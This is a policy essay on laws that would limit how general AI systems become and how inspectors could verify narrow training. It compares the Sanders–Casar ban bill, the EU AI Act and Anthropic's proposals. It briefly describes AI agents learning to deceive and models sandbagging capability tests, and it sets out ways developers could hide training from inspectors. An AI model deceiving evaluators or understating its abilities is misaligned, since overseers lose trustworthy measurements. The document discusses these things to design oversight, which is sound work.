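A press release of 23 September, reproduced in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines the banned AI more loosely, as one that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains" or that could destroy or disempower humanity. A system that equalled professionals in 100 of 300 occupations would probably match people across "a broad range" of tasks, but it would not exceed them across most domains. The press release also omits the clause on easy modification, but it is a paraphrase, so the omission does not establish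 that the sponsors dropped the clause from the bill.

The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Deception is an awkward test because the small bargaining agents of 2017 learned to feign interest in items that had no value to them, and few people would call those agents a step towards superintelligence. This part of the bill limits dangerous abilities, any of which a narrow system could have.

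The bill would stop development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, though Casar said it would not pause all AI systems. Once the rules were in place, developers would submit plans before starting work and get approval before releasing a system to the public. Individuals who broke the bans could go to prison for up to 20 years.

The bill had no number when its sponsors presented it on 23 September. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, described it as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Casar was still campaigning for it on 30 November. Unless it passes before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, according to *Anthropic CEO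 names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), but President Trump could veto anything they pass. He told the United Nations in September that the US would encourage superintelligence and "not rein it in", according to *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* in Common Dreams.

*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported in September that a UK bill also sought to ban superintelligent AI. It is a private member's bill, a type that rarely becomes law without the government's support. The campaign group ControlAI had already proposed limiting the breadth of AI systems in its 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, by stopping them from reaching superhuman ability at general tasks.

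### Rules that define generality without limiting it

The European Union's AI Act contains the most important test of generality already in force. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", regardless of how the company sells it. The Act does not include the comparison with human performance that is central to the Sanders–Casar bill, so a model can count as general-purpose even if it is worse than people at every task.

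The European Commission's guidelines add a rough numerical test. They normally treat a language model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations, unless it can in fact do only a narrow set of tasks. A common rule of thumb gives the figure for a particular model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a seven-billion-parameter model on 5.9 trillion tokens, as with the smaller Olmo 3 models, takes about 2.5 × 10²³ operations. A version given reasoning training only in mathematics would probably count as general-purpose, because its pretraining already passes the compute threshold and it can still write, translate and answer questions.

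The Act requires the developer of such a model to document it and publish a summary of its training content. If the training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and the developer must also assess and reduce that risk. None of these duties stops a developer from adding domains. The Act could even slightly weaken the case for narrow reasoning training, since a developer that leaves office work and tool use out of training will usually have the same duties as one that includes them.

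Anthropic's proposals are further from limiting breadth. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory testing for risks from cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. In October, Politico obtained a draft bill Anthropic had shown to members of Congress. Under the draft, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

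A standard of imminent risk is hard to apply to the worry behind domain-bound training, because a model that has become a competent planner across the whole world may pose no imminent danger to anyone in particular until it acts. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates objected that the leaked draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic promised to revise it.

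Amodei's outline of 30 November is stricter. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describes five rules. Companies would assess the risks of training models and using them internally, as well as the risks of releasing them. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access like that of employees. A developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones. The government could block training or deployment if a model's abilities passed certain limits without matching progress in safeguards.

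Blocking training under that last rule could temporarily keep a model from becoming more general, but only as a side effect. A developer could train on every commercial domain if its safeguards kept up, while a narrow model that was very good at hacking could fail to meet the rule. The waiting period limits how quickly developers can proceed. Amodei's outline also leaves companies liable for harm even when they follow the new rules, but unlike Aguirre's plan, it gives narrow systems no special protection from liability.

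| Proposal or law | Test of breadth | Other triggers | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's plan | High generality combined with high autonomy and intelligence | Computing used | Prohibits the combination and favours narrower systems |
| Sanders–Casar summary | Matches or exceeds people across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or is easy to modify to do so | Ability to disempower humanity | Bans the system |
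| Sanders–Casar press release | Exceeds people "across most domains" | Ability to destroy or disempower humanity | Bans the system |
| EU AI Act | Performs "a wide range of distinct tasks" | Computing used in training | Adds duties but allows any breadth |
| Anthropic's October draft | None | Imminent, very large harm from listed causes | Blocks particular dangerous models |
| Amodei's November outline | None | Abilities that outrun safeguards | Limits pace and dangerous abilities |

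### Objections to a ban on breadth

The cognitive scientist Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, opposes the bill, although he supports a federal AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary. He argues that a permanent ban on all research into superhuman AI is too broad, and that the US would fall behind if it adopted one alone. He also thinks the bill focuses on hypothetical dangers at the expense of present ones. He was responding to an early summary, since he wrote on the day the sponsors announced the bill, nearly three weeks before they presented the legislation.

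Marcus's most useful objection for a policy on breadth is that the bill's use of benchmarks is naive. Any comparison with human performance has to specify which humans and which tasks. If a model beats the average adult on 80 of 100 tests but beats experienced professionals on only 25, it exceeds human performance across most domains only when the standard is the average adult. Marcus worries that authoritarians could exploit this vagueness, and a developer could also exploit it by choosing the tests. Aguirre makes a similar complaint about the phrase "human-level AI".

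Marcus prefers Aguirre's proposed language, which would let developers continue with narrowly scoped tools, and with systems significantly below the current frontier in software development, cyber and autonomous abilities. They could build systems with more "combined intelligence, generality, and autonomy" only after demonstrating to an independent authority that they could align and control those systems. This would give companies something to work towards. However, if "current" means the date of each new model, the permitted level will rise every time a developer gets approval for a better one, so lawmakers would need to fix a level and revise it deliberately.

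The most politically powerful objection is competition with China. Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Amodei rejects a pause or ban as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. If the US kept its systems narrow and China did not, the world would still get general agents, and the US would have less influence over how they behaved.

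This is a good argument against a permanent ban by one country, but a weaker one against any restraint at all. Trump also says the US is ahead of China "by a lot", and a country with a large lead could delay somewhat and still be ahead. Amodei wants to use the lead this way. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that he would combine domestic rules with a block on shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off Chinese access to foreign data centres, and crack down on distillation.

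Sanders would rather negotiate. His bill would commit the US to seeking an international ban, a task he compares to the nuclear arms talks between Reagan and Gorbachev. Aguirre argues that neither country would win the race, because a superintelligent system would take power from whoever built it. That argument will not persuade someone who expects developers to control such systems. The comparison with nuclear weapons also depends on inspection, which would be harder for AI. Uranium enrichment requires large and distinctive plants, whereas a developer can teach a model mathematics and office work in the same building on the same chips.

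### Counting compute

Inspectors can count compute without much trust in the developer. Only a handful of companies make specialised AI chips, so Aguirre thinks a government could track the chips through the supply chain and use hardware features to measure or limit what they do. Large data centres are also hard to hide, because they need land, power and cooling. In March 2026, Sanders introduced another bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would halt construction of new data centres. According to Congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, the bill would also require the Energy Department to publish quarterly reports on each AI data centre and give it powers of inspection and subpoena to check the figures.

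These methods could detect a forbidden pretraining run, but not a small run that adds a domain. Wu and colleagues trained their tool-use specialist in 700 GPU-hours. Assuming each GPU did 400 trillion useful operations a second, that is about 10²¹ operations, or 0.4 per cent of the pretraining compute of the smaller Olmo 3 models. Measuring electricity use also would not show whether the training tasks were proofs or expense reports.

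Larger models need larger training runs, but large developers also have more chips on which to hide them. If the compute required grew in proportion to model size, training a trillion-parameter model to use tools would take 175,000 GPU-hours. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs provides 72 million GPU-hours in a 30-day month, so the run would use about 0.24 per cent of the month's total. An inspector who could account for 99 per cent of the cluster's time could still miss it.

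International proposals have mostly avoided this problem by limiting the total amount of training. In 2025 the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, published a draft agreement for a coalition led by the US and China. It would limit the scale of training and verify compliance by tracking AI chips and checking what people use them for. It would also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the limits harder to verify. Such an agreement could slow every kind of AI progress, but it doesn't distinguish a narrow model from a general one of the same size.

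### Lists and records of training

Inspectors need information from inside the company to check what subjects a model was trained on. The simplest source would be a signed list of every environment, dataset and teacher model used to train the finished model. A false list could be grounds for prosecution, and employees who helped to write one would know they were deceiving a regulator. Inspectors could also compare the list with invoices from the companies that sell environments. For example, a developer that had bought 50 simulated office applications would have trouble explaining why none of them were on the list for its mathematics model.

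Lists of training environments would miss any that a developer built itself and left off. Descriptions can also mislead without being false. A developer might list "software engineering" for an environment with a code host, a project tracker and an imitation of Slack, where the model spends half its time negotiating deadlines.

Training records contain more detail. An RL run produces the task, the model's attempts and the score for each attempt, and inspectors could read a random sample. If a share f of the records comes from an excluded domain and the inspector reads n of them, then:

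chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| Share from the excluded domain | 30 records | 300 records | 3,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 26% | 95% |

In the mixed-training experiments, workplace tasks made up 12 per cent of the tool-use training mixture. An inspector who read 30 records from such a mixture would almost certainly find one of these tasks. Even if their share were only 0.1 per cent, one would probably appear in 3,000 records, which a small team could read in a few weeks.

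The calculation assumes that the inspector gets all the records and recognises what they contain. A developer could leave a separate training run out of the records, then merge the resulting specialist into the declared model in a few minutes. Distillation records could also mislead inspectors, because the student model may have been trained only on mathematics problems while its teacher was trained on everything. Inspectors would therefore need a history of every set of weights that contributed to the model, and would have to compare the compute in those histories with the compute they had counted. That comparison could uncover a large hidden run, but inspectors could mistake a small one for ordinary failed experiments.

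Excluded material would also be hard to recognise, because a scheduling problem written as a mathematics exercise may reward some of the strategies used to manage a project.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators could find things that the files omit. With access like an employee's, they could attend planning meetings, read internal messages and ask an engineer why a cluster was busy over the weekend. They would have a good chance of noticing a project that needed dozens of people, as large programmes to build training environments probably do. A small training job run by a few people would be easier to hide.

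Anthropic already works with such evaluators, according to InfoCom. But Amodei proposes that they assess danger, and an evaluator looking for dangerous abilities may have no reason to object to a new set of spreadsheet tasks. To enforce a limit on breadth, a law would have to assign evaluators to check breadth and give them access to training data as well as finished models.

Evaluators' independence would matter as much as their access. Anthropic's October draft would have let developers pay registered evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator could still worry about losing the next contract over an unfavorable result. A regulator could reduce that pressure by collecting fees from all developers and assigning the evaluators itself.

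There may also be more material than people can read. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio et al.) reports that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, and that their staff may struggle to understand and verify this oversight. Outside evaluators would have the same difficulty and less experience with the company's systems.

### Testing outside the permitted domain

An inspector can also test what the model can do, regardless of its training history. For a mathematics-only model, this means testing negotiation, office work, tool use and long-term planning. Unlike training records, these tests can reveal broad abilities whatever their source, including merging, distillation or unexpected transfer from mathematics.

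A good score would not prove that the developer broke a rule about training. The Qwen model that learned only mathematics became better at planning, and its developer could have produced honest records. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to regulate the training or the resulting abilities. A limit on abilities fits the safety concern better, but it would sometimes punish a developer that had kept its training narrow. A sensible compromise might exempt a developer from penalties if its records showed narrow training, but prevent it from releasing the model.

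A low score on a capability test is less reliable than a high one, because some models can recognise a test and understate their abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. Ordinary tests can also miss abilities that appear only after many attempts or with better tools. No standard test measures strategic awareness.

Brief retraining would make these tests much more informative. The Singapore Consensus includes a version of this in its research priorities, in which testers deliberately retrain a model for harm before its release to see what it could do. Inspectors could test for breadth the same way, by giving the model a fixed amount of training in each excluded domain. If its planning score jumped after a day of training, the model was already close to having that excluded ability, even if every training record was accurate. The same test could precisely define "can easily be modified".

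### Models that anyone can download

All of these checks require a developer that an inspector can visit. When a company publishes a model's weights, other people can train the model in new domains or merge specialist models on their own computers, and the original developer may never find out.

The Singapore Consensus estimates that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability. If a law kept the leading companies' models narrow but did not cover open-weight models, people outside those companies might be able to build a comparable general agent within about a year. The delay could be longer if open-weight models depend heavily on learning from the leading closed ones, which the law would keep narrow.

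Bengio and colleagues say that careful filtering of training data is currently the hardest safeguard to remove from a published model. But filtering is better suited to keeping out knowledge of particular weapons than to keeping out planning ability. The Singapore Consensus also calls for research into ways of removing abilities so that later retraining does not restore them. If such methods worked for broad planning, a developer could publish a specialist mathematics model without also publishing most of a general agent.

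Until then, the practical choice is whether to restrict publication. Aguirre favours strong restrictions on releasing powerful systems, like those on details of nuclear and explosive technology, because users can usually remove the safeguards from an open model. He accepts that this conflicts with spreading power more widely. The restrictions would also burden researchers, who have learned much of what they know about transfer between domains from open models and use them for most experiments on narrow training.

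A restriction can apply only to future releases, because people around the world already have copies of Qwen, DeepSeek and other open models on their own machines, and no government can recall them. Any new law would have to accept the breadth those models already have, plus whatever their owners can afford to add through further training.
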